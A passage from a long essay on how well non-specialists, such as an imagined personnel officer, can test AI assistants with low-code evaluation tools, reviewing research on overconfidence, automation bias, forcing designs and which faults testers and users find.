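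This kind of knowledge seems to carry over from one field to another. Husain, speaking only from his own experience, says he often finds obvious faults in specialised products whose subject he doesn't know, such as a chatbot that loses track of the conversation when people send several short texts in a row.

### How much of this people can learn, or a tool can do

One objection is that none of this work requires a degree. A single spreadsheet cell can calculate the upper bound, and a platform could show the result beside every pass rate. The platform could also run each question several times, reword it and add a few standard attacks. Nurture Boss did its error analysis with notes and a spreadsheet.

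Software already automates some of the method. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) presents Error Discovery, a tool that updates the list of failure modes as a reviewer writes notes, checks earlier conversations for each new pattern and picks the next conversations to read. Langfuse, which makes software for reviewing traces, offers a prompt that has an AI agent collect the traces, group the notes and calculate the failure rates, while the user makes the judgments about the field.

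Both tools still need a person to read and decide. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (Bakshi, 2025) reports that when ChatGPT grouped a set of notes in one of the course's lessons, it left out the category for cases where the assistant hadn't used its tool. Husain and Shankar warn that a model might file complaints about "lag" under general performance problems, which would hide how many users find the product slow. The officer would have to know her notes well enough to catch such errors. A tool also can't determine whose questions the test should represent.

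There is little evidence on how quickly people learn to do this. *AI Evals* says that Husain and Shankar have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, but attendance doesn't show how much better those people now test, and the two sell the course. The educators whom Xiao and colleagues studied missed most hostile uses despite a unit on evaluating AI output, which suggests that a short general unit isn't enough. The study is weak evidence on whether a few hours spent on the list above would help, because the educators' course wasn't built around that list and there was no untrained group for comparison.

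Specialists make serious mistakes too. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular tests of AI agents. In a test on airline bookings, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Caban also surveyed 55 hand-picked papers on testing agents, and 26 of them gave no measure of how far graders agreed beyond chance. Even careful reviewers get tired, and according to *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, a practitioner's guide, they can miss as many as 50% of defects after hundreds of samples.

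Time may be a bigger obstacle for the officer than difficulty. Husain and Shankar say that error analysis and evaluation took 60% to 80% of development time in their own projects, and she also has a personnel department to help run. But the minimum they suggest is half an hour reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. If she reads 40 randomly chosen conversations, she has a slightly better than even chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 50, and she will recognise a wrong answer about leave.

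## The case that easy tools produce unearned trust, and whether design can prevent it

After her second run, the officer has a table with 38 of 40 rows marked "pass". She could still read forty real conversations, but the table makes that feel unnecessary, and critics of low-code testing expect most people to stop there. The passes look like proof that the assistant works, and the people who rely on them most are the least able to say what the table leaves out. A specialist who has seen a grader pass nonsense may check a few of the passing rows, but the officer has no such experience to make her suspicious.

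If the critics are right, a testing tool can leave its user worse off than having no tool. After seeing a score of 95%, the officer may tell her director that the assistant is ready for everyone. If she had only the five questions she first typed into the chat window, she would know that she had barely tested it, and she might offer it to one department first.

She could get there by at least three different mistakes:

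- Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output with less scrutiny than one would otherwise give. The grader passes a reply that gives the head office rules to someone in the smaller office. The officer would have spotted the error if she had read the reply, but she saw "pass" and moved on.
- Misplaced confidence in one's own checking doesn't require a machine's verdict. The officer wrote the questions, found a fault and fixed it, so she feels she has been thorough. She never asked about jury service.
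- Trust can also come from a tool's professional look. The score sits in a tidy column in a Microsoft product, and she assumes that somebody competent decided what it should measure.

These problems need separating because fixing one may not fix another. If Copilot Studio hid the grader's verdict until the officer had judged each reply herself, she would probably catch the parental leave error, but she would still have no test question about jury service.

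### Confidence in one's own checking

The best numbers on unearned trust in easy tools are old and come from spreadsheets. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) describes an experiment in which 80 business-school students, who had all taken a spreadsheet course, built a two-year income forecast and then estimated the chance that they had made a mistake. The 35 who worked alone put it at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. Groups of three put it at 13%, and 27% of their spreadsheets contained errors. After one class had seen these results, well over half of the students who had worked alone still raised a hand when asked whether they thought their own spreadsheet was correct.

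In a second experiment, 55 students estimated their chance of error when building two spreadsheets, and the average estimate fell from 49% before the work to 38% after it. Panko thinks that people catch some of their own slips along the way and conclude that they are good at catching them. The officer could easily make the same inference after fixing the parental leave fault and seeing the score go up, but the higher score reflects only a fault she was able to find.

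The students also had trouble seeing how small risks add up. They estimated the chance of an error in a single cell at 12.5% on average. One of the tasks needed 42 cells, and at that rate an error somewhere in the spreadsheet would be almost certain (99.6%, if errors are independent). People can make the same mistake when they read an assistant's pass rate for single replies. If an assistant gets 95% of its replies right and its errors are independent, only about 60% of its ten-reply conversations will be free of mistakes.

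People seem to check AI-written formulas even less closely. pairprogramming's *Beyond The Final Answer* (2025) reprints a passage by Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues about GridBook, a spreadsheet that let people type what they wanted in ordinary language. GridBook showed them their request, the formula it had produced and the result. They mostly judged the formula by "eyeballing" the result, and seldom read the formula or tested it on other inputs. Eyeballing works when a wrong result looks wrong. In the passage, Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues don't count the errors people missed, and say only that some users "might overestimate" the AI's accuracy. The passage is therefore much weaker evidence of how far people trust the AI than of how they check its work.

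People also ask for less advice when they feel sure of their own abilities, according to earlier research cited in the 2025 paper *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. A tester who wrongly believes she was thorough is therefore less likely to consult a specialist who could correct her.

### When the machine is wrong and people follow it

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, usually with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. On the multiple-choice questions, people considerably overestimated the models' accuracy.

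The researchers also measured how often a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, scored 75% to 78%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a reason to be careful with graders like those in Copilot Studio, which print an explanation beside each verdict. A fluent explanation of why a reply passed may reassure the officer even when the grader is wrong.

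Following the model was often sensible, though. On the multiple-choice questions, people went along with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They had nothing better to go on because they knew little about the subjects, whereas the officer knows about leave. These models are also several generations old, and there would be less room to overestimate a more accurate one.

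*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports a set of experiments that tried to separate following AI advice from following good advice. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong.

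| Experiment | How people got the AI's answer | Answered "don't know": without AI / with AI | Answered correctly: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from the live model | 36% / 6% | Not reported |
| 1b | On request, from saved wrong answers | 44% / 3% | Not reported |
| 2 | On request, from saved answers | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 3 | On request, from saved answers | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
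| 4 | Shown automatically | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |

These figures are for people whose pay didn't depend on their answers. Only the second experiment measured confidence, which rose on average from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when the AI was available.

Press reports combined results from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents the fall in "don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, the fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% and the rise in confidence as though they described the same people. The first result comes from experiment 1b, the second from several experiments pooled together, and the third from experiment 2. The results point the same way across the experiments, so the summary isn't badly misleading. A reader could more easily miss that the advice was deliberately wrong. When the researchers tried three newer models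 from leading companies on the same questions, the models often answered correctly, except on the hardest ones.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who took the advice can't have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. That seems a little too strong, since the participants didn't know the model was bad at film details, and someone whose chatbot is usually right might reasonably expect it to be right about films too. The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. People with the AI got fewer questions right than people with no help, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

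Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. When the AI was available, this raised correct answers by five to seven percentage points, and people who had to request its advice did so less often. "Don't know" answers never rose above 8%. The officer has more at stake than ten cents, since colleagues who get bad advice will complain to her, but nobody has tested how much difference that kind of stake makes.

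None of the participants was testing an AI system. The closest case for the officer is a reply she isn't sure about, perhaps on a rule that only the smaller office uses. She might count it as correct if a grader marked it "pass", whereas without a grader she might set it aside and ask someone at that office.

Overtrust can also occur when the advice is good. WBUR (2026) describes an experiment with 20 logic questions from the American law school admissions test, in which people who used AI scored three points higher than people who didn't, but overestimated their own scores by four points. A low-code testing platform could similarly lead officers to test more than they otherwise would and to be too sure of the results.

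### Whether specialists are better protected

Film quizzes unsurprisingly fool members of the public, but the argument for specialist testers depends on specialists resisting a tool that looks authoritative. A study of data scientists gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied software that charts what drives a model's predictions. They gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company one of two such tools and a model that predicted income from census data. The participants were meant to notice six problems, most of which the researchers had planted in the data. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, so that predicted income jumped at exactly that age.

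On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six. Four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that three of the job categories were the same category under different names. They nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the jump at 38, admitted not knowing the reason, and concluded that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it so clearly. Another reasoned that a publicly available tool must be doing something right. This is trust in the tool's look and reputation, from people whose job is to build models. (Spreadsheet users showed something similar in the 1990s: according to Panko, people were most confident in spreadsheets that were long and neatly formatted, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error.)

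Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts whose labels the researchers had rearranged so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, so the charts' content did affect their judgement. But they rated the model about as ready for use as the other group did, and few people in either group voiced any suspicion. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready. For each of the three kinds of chart, at most 6% could accurately explain what its score meant.

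People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. But experience was only weakly correlated with confidence in the model (−0.27), accounting for about 7% of the differences in confidence between people. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in sabotaged charts. Understanding the particular chart seems to have mattered more than years in the field.

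The study shows that a qualification is not enough when the tool is unfamiliar and the output looks finished, as when an evaluation specialist opens a new low-code platform for the first time. It does not show that specialists are no safer than the officer, because the researchers excluded people without machine-learning experience and so had nobody like her for comparison. Their findings about experience suggest that she would have done worse. The study also used interpretability charts, which are less familiar than a pass rate.

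General knowledge about AI may even make the problem worse. PsyPost, covering what appears to be the same law-test research, reports that people who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. Such a questionnaire measures what people know about AI, not how much practice they have at finding its mistakes.

According to a plausible account in the older research that Panko reviews, people become well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, when they get feedback on their judgements and study it. Expert bridge players are well calibrated because they learn from every hand whether they judged it correctly, and they go over the result. Blackjack dealers see at least as many cards but have no reason to study the outcome, and they judge the odds no better than anyone else. In a study of spreadsheet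 error-finding, business students with more than 250 hours of spreadsheet experience were faster than beginners but found no more errors.

On this account, a specialist who regularly compares test scores with users' later complaints has some protection, while one who hands over a report and never hears what happened has little. The officer also gets some feedback, because employees will come to her when they notice that the assistant has misled them. But someone who took too little parental leave on its advice may never find out.

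### What the remedies achieve

The easiest remedy is to warn people how common errors are. In Panko's second experiment, 28 of the 55 students read a warning in bold type that 80% of earlier students had made errors on one of the two spreadsheet tasks and 40% on the other. Before starting, the warned students put their chance of error at 56%, compared with 37% for the rest. After they finished, the estimates were 43% and 31%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A quarter of the warned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% of the others.

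That is more than three times as many, but the difference is between about seven students and two. It is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one assumes beforehand that a warning can't do harm. Three-quarters of the warned students also still got at least one spreadsheet wrong. But the warning took almost no effort to give, and it was better than a standard disclaimer because it gave a failure rate for the specific task. A platform could similarly tell the officer how often assistants that passed 95% of their makers' own questions later failed with real users, though the platform's owner would have to collect that data first.

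Explanations have a worse record. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient three times out of four. One group saw each suggestion at once with an explanation. A second group also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. The researchers compared these with three designs meant to force people to think:

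- In the first, people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- In the second, they had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that force thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
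| Found the right ingredient across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People who saw a wrong suggestion with an explanation still found the right ingredient far less often than people who had no help. The forcing designs recovered a little under half of that loss. They increased correct choices by 0.66 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an interface change, and reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions by 0.36 standard deviations.

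However, the third row of the table shows that forcing people to think made no difference to how often they were right across all the questions. If they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right, presumably because they rejected more good suggestions. These effects cancel out for someone choosing a meal, but probably not for a tester. If the officer wrongly doubts a pass, she wastes a minute reading a good reply, but if she wrongly accepts one, the fault reaches her colleagues.

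People found the forcing designs more complex, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, but their trust in the system and their wish to use it fell only slightly, and neither fall was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues do report a trade-off, because people who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. This is a problem for a company that designs for user satisfaction. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, the forcing designs led to significant improvement only among people who enjoy mental effort.

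The three forcing designs in the experiment didn't differ significantly from each other, so it can't show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait, though it is often taken as support for judging first. The 2026 film experiments suggest that having to press a button for the AI's answer doesn't force much thought. People pressed it on about five questions out of six, and "don't know" answers were nearly as rare as when the answer simply appeared. These experiments never had people answer before they saw the advice, so they don't test the judge-first design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, a 2026 paper that applies the same family of designs to AI-assisted writing, cites earlier research to warn that too much friction can tire people and make their work worse.

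The larger drawback for the officer is time. A 30-second wait on each of forty questions adds twenty minutes to every run. Judging each reply before seeing the grader's verdict means reading all forty, which is the work she bought the grader to avoid. She could compromise by judging ten randomly chosen replies first and leaving the rest to the grader.

Showing an AI's uncertainty helps people when the uncertainty is accurate. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study of 184 people solving logic puzzles with AI help, found that well-calibrated confidence scores raised the accuracy of their decisions by 20%, while badly calibrated scores raised it by only 2%. People accepted wrong advice when it came with high confidence and rejected correct advice when it came with low confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated that people would judge a model's answers more accurately if its wording matched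 its internal confidence, so that it wrote "I am not sure" only when its confidence was low. Their own choices would be no better, however, because they would know an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one. The officer, unlike them, can look up the policy.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, reports research with a contrary result, in which an AI that overstated its confidence helped people get more answers right overall, even though it sometimes misled them. Overstating confidence may be a good way to get people to use an adviser that is usually right, but it is a poor model for a testing tool, because the tool's purpose is to show users how much confidence the system deserves.

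A grader's stated confidence in its verdict will help only if someone has checked it, and nobody has done that for a grader the officer wrote yesterday. A platform could instead show her the upper bound on the failure rate, about 15% in her case, beside the score. None of these studies tested showing such a bound to someone running a test, so it is unclear whether she would consider it or focus only on the 95%.

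A tool can also choose which replies the user should read. The figures from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this could work, because the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did. If the tool listed the least confident replies first, the officer would probably find more faults per hour than by following her own hunches. The list would do badly on errors the model makes confidently, so she would want some randomly chosen replies on it too. The parental leave error may well be a confident one, since the assistant copied its answer straight from the handbook. The problem Panko noticed could also arise here. If the tool quickly leads her to five faults and she fixes them all, she may become more confident that none are left.

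Some people in the low-code business think the platform itself should enforce careful checking. nocode.tech's *AI Advice Made People 3x Less Accurate and 2x More Confident* uses the film experiments to argue for "governed" platforms, which record every change and require human review before release, but those experiments didn't test any platform. A record would show that the officer ran a test and that her manager approved the assistant, even if both had looked only at the score. Compulsory review is more promising, provided that the reviewer has to judge some replies before seeing how the grader marked them.

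Better design also helps specialists. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, a 2021 paper on a tool for explaining models, reports that most of the ten machine-learning practitioners who tried the tool could answer questions with it, but they struggled with background ideas such as how common each outcome was to begin with. The paper recommends a proper tutorial even for experienced users. The data scientists who missed the jump at age 38 also had a tutorial, so the tutorial's quality presumably matters a lot.

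### An experiment on low-code testing tools

All of this evidence comes from studies of spreadsheets, quizzes, meals and charts. To find out whether a low-code testing platform raises or lowers overtrust, researchers would have to give one to people like the officer and compare how confident they are in their conclusions with how accurate those conclusions are.

Researchers could start by building two similar-looking assistants that answer questions about staff leave, then have personnel experts grade each one on several hundred real questions to measure its failure rate. Suppose one fails on 5% of questions and the other on 25%. The researchers would then recruit personnel staff, randomly assign each person to one of the assistants, and give everyone two hours with one of three sets of tools: a chat window, a chat window with a testing platform, or the same platform with verdicts hidden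 until the user has judged ten replies. At the end, each person would estimate how many of the next hundred questions the assistant will get wrong and decide whether to release it. Some payment would depend on that decision.

The experiment must include both a good assistant and a bad one. With only the bad one, a platform that made people expect more failures from any assistant would look like a success. People with only a chat window might expect about ten failures in a hundred from either assistant. If people with the platform expect five from the good assistant and twenty from the bad one, the platform has helped them judge each assistant. If they expect four from both, it has made them more confident regardless of which assistant they were testing.

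A wrong estimate isn't always a sign of overtrust, since someone may have drawn forty easy questions by luck. So the researchers would also need to compare each person's confidence with what a careful analyst would conclude from the questions that person ran.

Small additions would separate the three mistakes. To test for automation bias, the researchers could make the grader pass a few plainly wrong replies for some users, then check whether those users miss faults that the chat-window group catches. To test whether the look of the tool raises confidence, they could give other users the same results in a plain text file and check whether they are less confident than people who saw the polished screen. Users with misplaced confidence in their own checking would estimate that the AI had improved after every fix, even when the fix made no difference on the experts' questions. A group of evaluation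 specialists would supply the comparison that the data scientist study lacked.

This study would need more than 700 personnel staff, before any of the additions. Two assistants and three sets of tools make six groups, and each group would need roughly 120 people to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. That is about the size of the reduction in following wrong suggestions in the meal experiment. The film experiments recruited over 800 people three times, but from the general public online.

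The owner of a platform could get part of the answer far more easily. Microsoft could ask every Copilot Studio maker, just before release, how many of the next hundred conversations they expect to go wrong. A month later, people could grade a random hundred, wherever company policy lets them read the conversations. Because makers choose whether to run tests, comparing those who did with those who didn't would prove little. Microsoft would learn much more by showing the test screens to a random half of new makers first.

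## Whether non-specialists find the failures that matter

How far a test can be trusted depends on what the tester didn't look for. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied people without AI expertise as they designed chatbots by writing prompts. The participants tested their prompts without a plan and tended to judge a prompt from a single conversation. They also expected the model to take instructions the way a person would.

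The personnel officer could make both mistakes. She tells the assistant to "use common sense about part-timers", as she might tell a new colleague, then asks how many days someone on a three-day week can carry over, and it answers correctly. A colleague who got that right would probably handle a two-and-a-half-day week too, because she would have understood the rule. The assistant may still get that case wrong, so its one correct answer is much weaker evidence that it can handle other part-time schedules.

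The study came out in May 2023, so its participants used models that are now more than three years old. Some of their trouble presumably arose because those models were worse at following instructions, and a prompt that failed then may well work now. But a better model doesn't stop testers from judging a prompt by one conversation, and it may even encourage the habit, because more first conversations go well.

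Later studies found similar problems. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) found that 120 beginning programmers at three institutions struggled both to write and to edit prompts for code. More recently, Xiao and colleagues examined records of 214 educators' chatbots from February 2025 to July 2026. Builders repeatedly tested and revised only 14% of the bots, ran a few checks on 29%, explored 39% casually and did no real testing on the rest. One builder's test of a physics tutor included the message "teach me something". For 61% of the bots that were tried at all, the builder's conversations all took place on a single day.

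People with technical expertise also test models informally. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly half of them AI experts and almost all the others technical practitioners. Of these, 82% said they had judged models by trying their own prompts and tasks. The survey doesn't show how many also ran formal tests.

Xiao and colleagues found no sign that more testing led to fewer failures. Among the 36 bots that reached outside users, the correlation between the number of test conversations and the later failure rate was 0.05. With so few bots, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, so a modest benefit is still possible. Builders may also have done the most testing on bots that were giving them trouble, which could hide a benefit.

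The builders' choice of tests probably mattered more. Giving away answers accounted for 38% of the failures in users' conversations but only 4% of those in the builders' own. Users tried to get answers out of eight of the bots, and the builders had tried this on two of them. Any teacher would have recognised the failure. To find a fault, a tester has to trigger it and then recognise it, and these educators mostly failed to trigger it.

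### Noticing a fault in a finished answer

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed faulty answers to ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development in Britain and the United States. All ten had a degree and used marketing data at work, but none had worked in programming or data science.

The participants read AI-written analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company. For each of eight tasks, such as explaining sudden peaks in sales, the language model Llama 3.1 wrote and ran code, then explained its methods and results in plain language. The researchers checked the explanations against the code, which the participants never saw. The study therefore tested whether people could spot a bad approach, but not whether they could spot mistakes in the code. Every analysis had at least one flaw.

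Virk and Liu took unusual care to prevent overtrust. A highlighted note beside each task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some are hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words before listing its shortcomings. They earned $8, and the three who did best got another $6.

Even so, participants didn't consistently catch any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. Four cases show the range:

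- The AI had to work out how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tried only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed.
- It explained peaks in sales without considering the season. Most people missed this, although seasonal demand is basic marketing knowledge.
- It looked for the mix of advertising, pricing and so on that would maximise sales, but kept each of these within the range the company had used before. Nobody pointed out that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had.
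- It had to add new factors that would help to predict sales. Nobody named one that it had left out.

People caught wrong statements more often than omissions. Lack of technical knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because about 72% of the flaws they identified involved technical content. Some of their objections were mistaken. For example, a real estate manager wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it, which is the reverse of normal practice.

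In a second survey, 18 new participants read analyses that the researchers had broken into clear steps. Half of each person's analyses also listed two alternatives to most of the AI's decisions. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the single-price error, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. On four of the other tasks, people found the most flaws when they had the alternatives, though the alternatives didn't point to most of these flaws. Reading the alternatives may have made people think harder. Virk and Liu call this early evidence.

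The warnings and the bonus make complacency an unlikely explanation for the results. Virk and Liu think participants struggled to apply what they knew to unfamiliar technical material, and several seemed unwilling to engage with the methods at all. But no data scientists read the same explanations, so we can't tell from this study how much better specialists would have done. In the chart study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists noticed fewer than half of the problems.

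The marketers were judging a description of statistical methods applied to a company that didn't exist, while the officer reads answers about a handbook she uses every week. She should be better than they were at spotting a wrong number of days, but she may be no better at spotting omissions. A reply that gives the right length of parental leave but doesn't mention that employees must request it twelve weeks ahead contains no false statement for her to notice.

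### What experts, users and models look for

Omissions are easier to notice with a list of what a good answer should contain. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared such lists written by five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users and five language models. None of the dietitians or teachers had written criteria for judging a language model before. The lay users had previously received help from a dietitian or nutritionist, or from a tutor or teaching assistant.

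Each participant worked through three scenarios in one field, such as advising a woman with Crohn's disease or giving a hint to a student stuck on an equation. They first read the request and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. Then they read three AI-written answers and spent about fifteen minutes revising or adding criteria.

The dietitians' criteria were specific. One required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. A lay user asked for every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A model-generated criterion required a detailed assessment of the added sugar and its possible effects, which is harder to check because it sets no limit.

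The researchers also counted criteria by subject. The table gives some of their averages, first for criteria written before seeing any answers, then for criteria written or revised afterwards.

| Subject of the criteria | Domain experts | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: safety of the diet | 1.2 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 | 1.2 / 0.2 |
| Nutrition: asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.4 | 0 / 0 |
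| Nutrition: ease of understanding | 0 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 1.2 / 0.4 |
| Mathematics: correct concepts | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0 / 0 | 4.2 / 2.2 |
| Mathematics: visual layout | 0 / 1.8 | 1.0 / 1.6 | 0 / 0.8 |

Lay users wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe, even after reading the answers. When one answer on weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian wrote a criterion ruling both out. The models were given the same answer but didn't flag it. The dietitians at first wrote no criteria about whether a patient would understand the advice, though some lay users did from the start.

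A longer list of criteria isn't necessarily better. Before seeing any answers, the models wrote about five times as many criteria on mathematical concepts as the teachers did, but the models' criteria were often generic, such as stating the quadratic formula correctly. These criteria also didn't reflect the purpose of a hint. One teacher wanted the reply to stop after the first step so that the student could do the next one, while a model's criterion required a breakdown of the steps that followed.

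After reading the answers, all three groups started to write criteria about things the answers already did well, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The dietitians and teachers may have learned something useful about presentation. They may also have started to treat whatever the AI happened to produce as the standard. Szymanski and colleagues take this second possibility seriously, and it is one reason they propose bringing people in at different stages:

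1. Domain experts write criteria from the task alone, before they see any answers.
2. Language models, also without seeing answers, add routine checks that a reply does everything the request asked for. They can help people turn vague wishes into statements that a grader can check.
3. Lay users read the answers and comment on clarity and layout, during usability tests that the developers would probably run anyway.
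4. If there is money for it, the experts come back and read the answers slowly, looking for anything wrong or missing.

This seems to conflict with the error analysis that Husain and Shankar teach, in which people read the outputs before they set criteria. The officer could do some of both. Before reading any replies, she lists the facts that a full answer on parental leave must include, such as the notice period. Then she reads the replies and notes anything that bothers her, whether or not it is on the list.

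The researchers haven't tried their order of work in practice, or tested whether anyone's criteria make grading more reliable. They studied what twenty people said they would look for, not what those people would find. The models' lists date from August 2024 and came from a deliberately simple prompt, so current models with better instructions would probably write better ones. The experts had no training in evaluation but could say in detail what a good answer contains, and that result is less likely to change with newer models or prompts.

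### What ordinary users find that experts overlook

Experts also tend to ask tidy questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes a method for building test sets, argues that a set made entirely from polished expert questions will miss important failure modes. Its method combines real questions, left mostly as people typed them, with expert-written questions about rare situations and generated questions that fill the gaps. The paper offers this argument as a reason for the design and doesn't measure how many failures the experts' questions would have missed.

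The educators' chatbots provide a rough measurement, since the builders had missed most of the hostile uses that people tried. Users also ran into hidden messages and timeouts that the builders had not seen in testing, though nobody had asked them to look for faults. A student who wants her homework done will test a chatbot persistently, but by the time she finds a fault, it has already given her the answers. Xiao and colleagues suggest learning from earlier users. A course could list the kinds of attack that people had tried on past chatbots, and each builder would then run one test conversation for each kind.

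Other approaches deliberately seek ordinary people's findings, through end-user audits such as Lam and colleagues' IndieLabel, or through public red-teaming exercises, in which organisers invite the public to try to make a system misbehave. The number of reports is a poor measure of a red-teaming exercise, because some will be duplicates or describe acceptable behaviour. To show that the public finds faults that specialists overlook, the organisers would have to confirm which reports are valid and then check how many of those faults specialists had already found.

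Ordinary people's judgement exposed a fault more clearly in content moderation. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared people's ratings of how toxic online comments were with those of the Perspective API, an automated scoring tool. The tool scored swear words too high and missed insults that didn't contain them. Of the comments that the tool scored high and people scored low, 82% were in the profanity category, including a mild complaint about "damn cultural colloquialisms". Of the comments that the tool scored low and people scored high, 39% were attacks on someone's identity and 17% were political.

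The participants did not need to know how the tool worked, since toxicity is largely a matter of what people find toxic. But someone rating a handful of comments could hardly have found this pattern. The researchers found it by comparing many people's ratings with the tool's scores and sorting the disagreements into types.

Software can do part of the specialist's job by suggesting situations to try. *Botender* describes a tool that generates scenarios meant to expose vague wording and unintended effects in a bot's instructions. For five days, 31 members of six communities on the chat platform Discord used it to design their own bots. The tool had generated 95% of the 800 test cases they saved. Of their edits to a bot's instructions, 59% responded to a specific case and 37% to a general issue. They rated the cases 6.3 out of 7 for revealing ways to improve the bot. In a separate online experiment,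 people found the tool's cases more useful for that purpose than standard generated ones.

Some of what they found was a matter of taste that no outsider could have settled. One group argued over whether a bot's replies touching on religion were acceptable, and approved the bot after seeing examples. Another hesitated over a joke "gaslighting" bot after seeing how dismissive its replies were. But the evidence for the tool is mostly the participants' own opinion, and the field study didn't compare the faults they found with those a specialist would have found. It also required every participant to create or edit a proposal each day, so the amount of activity doesn't show how much people would test by choice.

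### Which faults show in a single answer

The marketers, the educators and the comment raters ran into different kinds of fault, and whether a non-specialist can find one seems to depend a good deal on what she has to look at. Some faults are visible in one answer to a reader who knows the field. Others appear only across many answers, or in steps that the assistant doesn't show. The officer's assistant could have any of these:

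| Fault | What reveals it | Who is likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| It gives a part-timer the full-time holiday allowance | One reply | Someone who knows the policy |
| It leaves out the notice period for parental leave | One reply, compared with what a full answer needs | Someone who knows the policy and listed the facts first |
| It tells a caller who claims to be a manager about a colleague's sick days | One reply, but only to a hostile question | Almost anyone, once somebody asks |
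| It gives vaguer answers to people who write imperfect English | Many replies, side by side | Someone who thinks to compare them |
| It takes the right figure from last year's handbook | The record of what it looked up | Someone who reads that record |

The last fault does no harm until the policy changes. The assistant will then give wrong answers even though nobody has edited it. The officer could read every reply this year and find nothing wrong. Virk and Liu excluded hidden errors like this from their study because a reader who sees only the explanation cannot catch them.

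People who know the field sometimes miss a fault even in a single answer. The marketers had the analyses in front of them and knew about seasonal demand, but most didn't think of it. Harder faults, meanwhile, don't always need a specialist to read the answers. If a platform put replies to messages in fluent and imperfect English side by side, the officer could probably see the difference herself. A specialist would be needed to know that the comparison was worth making, but could build it into the tool once for everybody.

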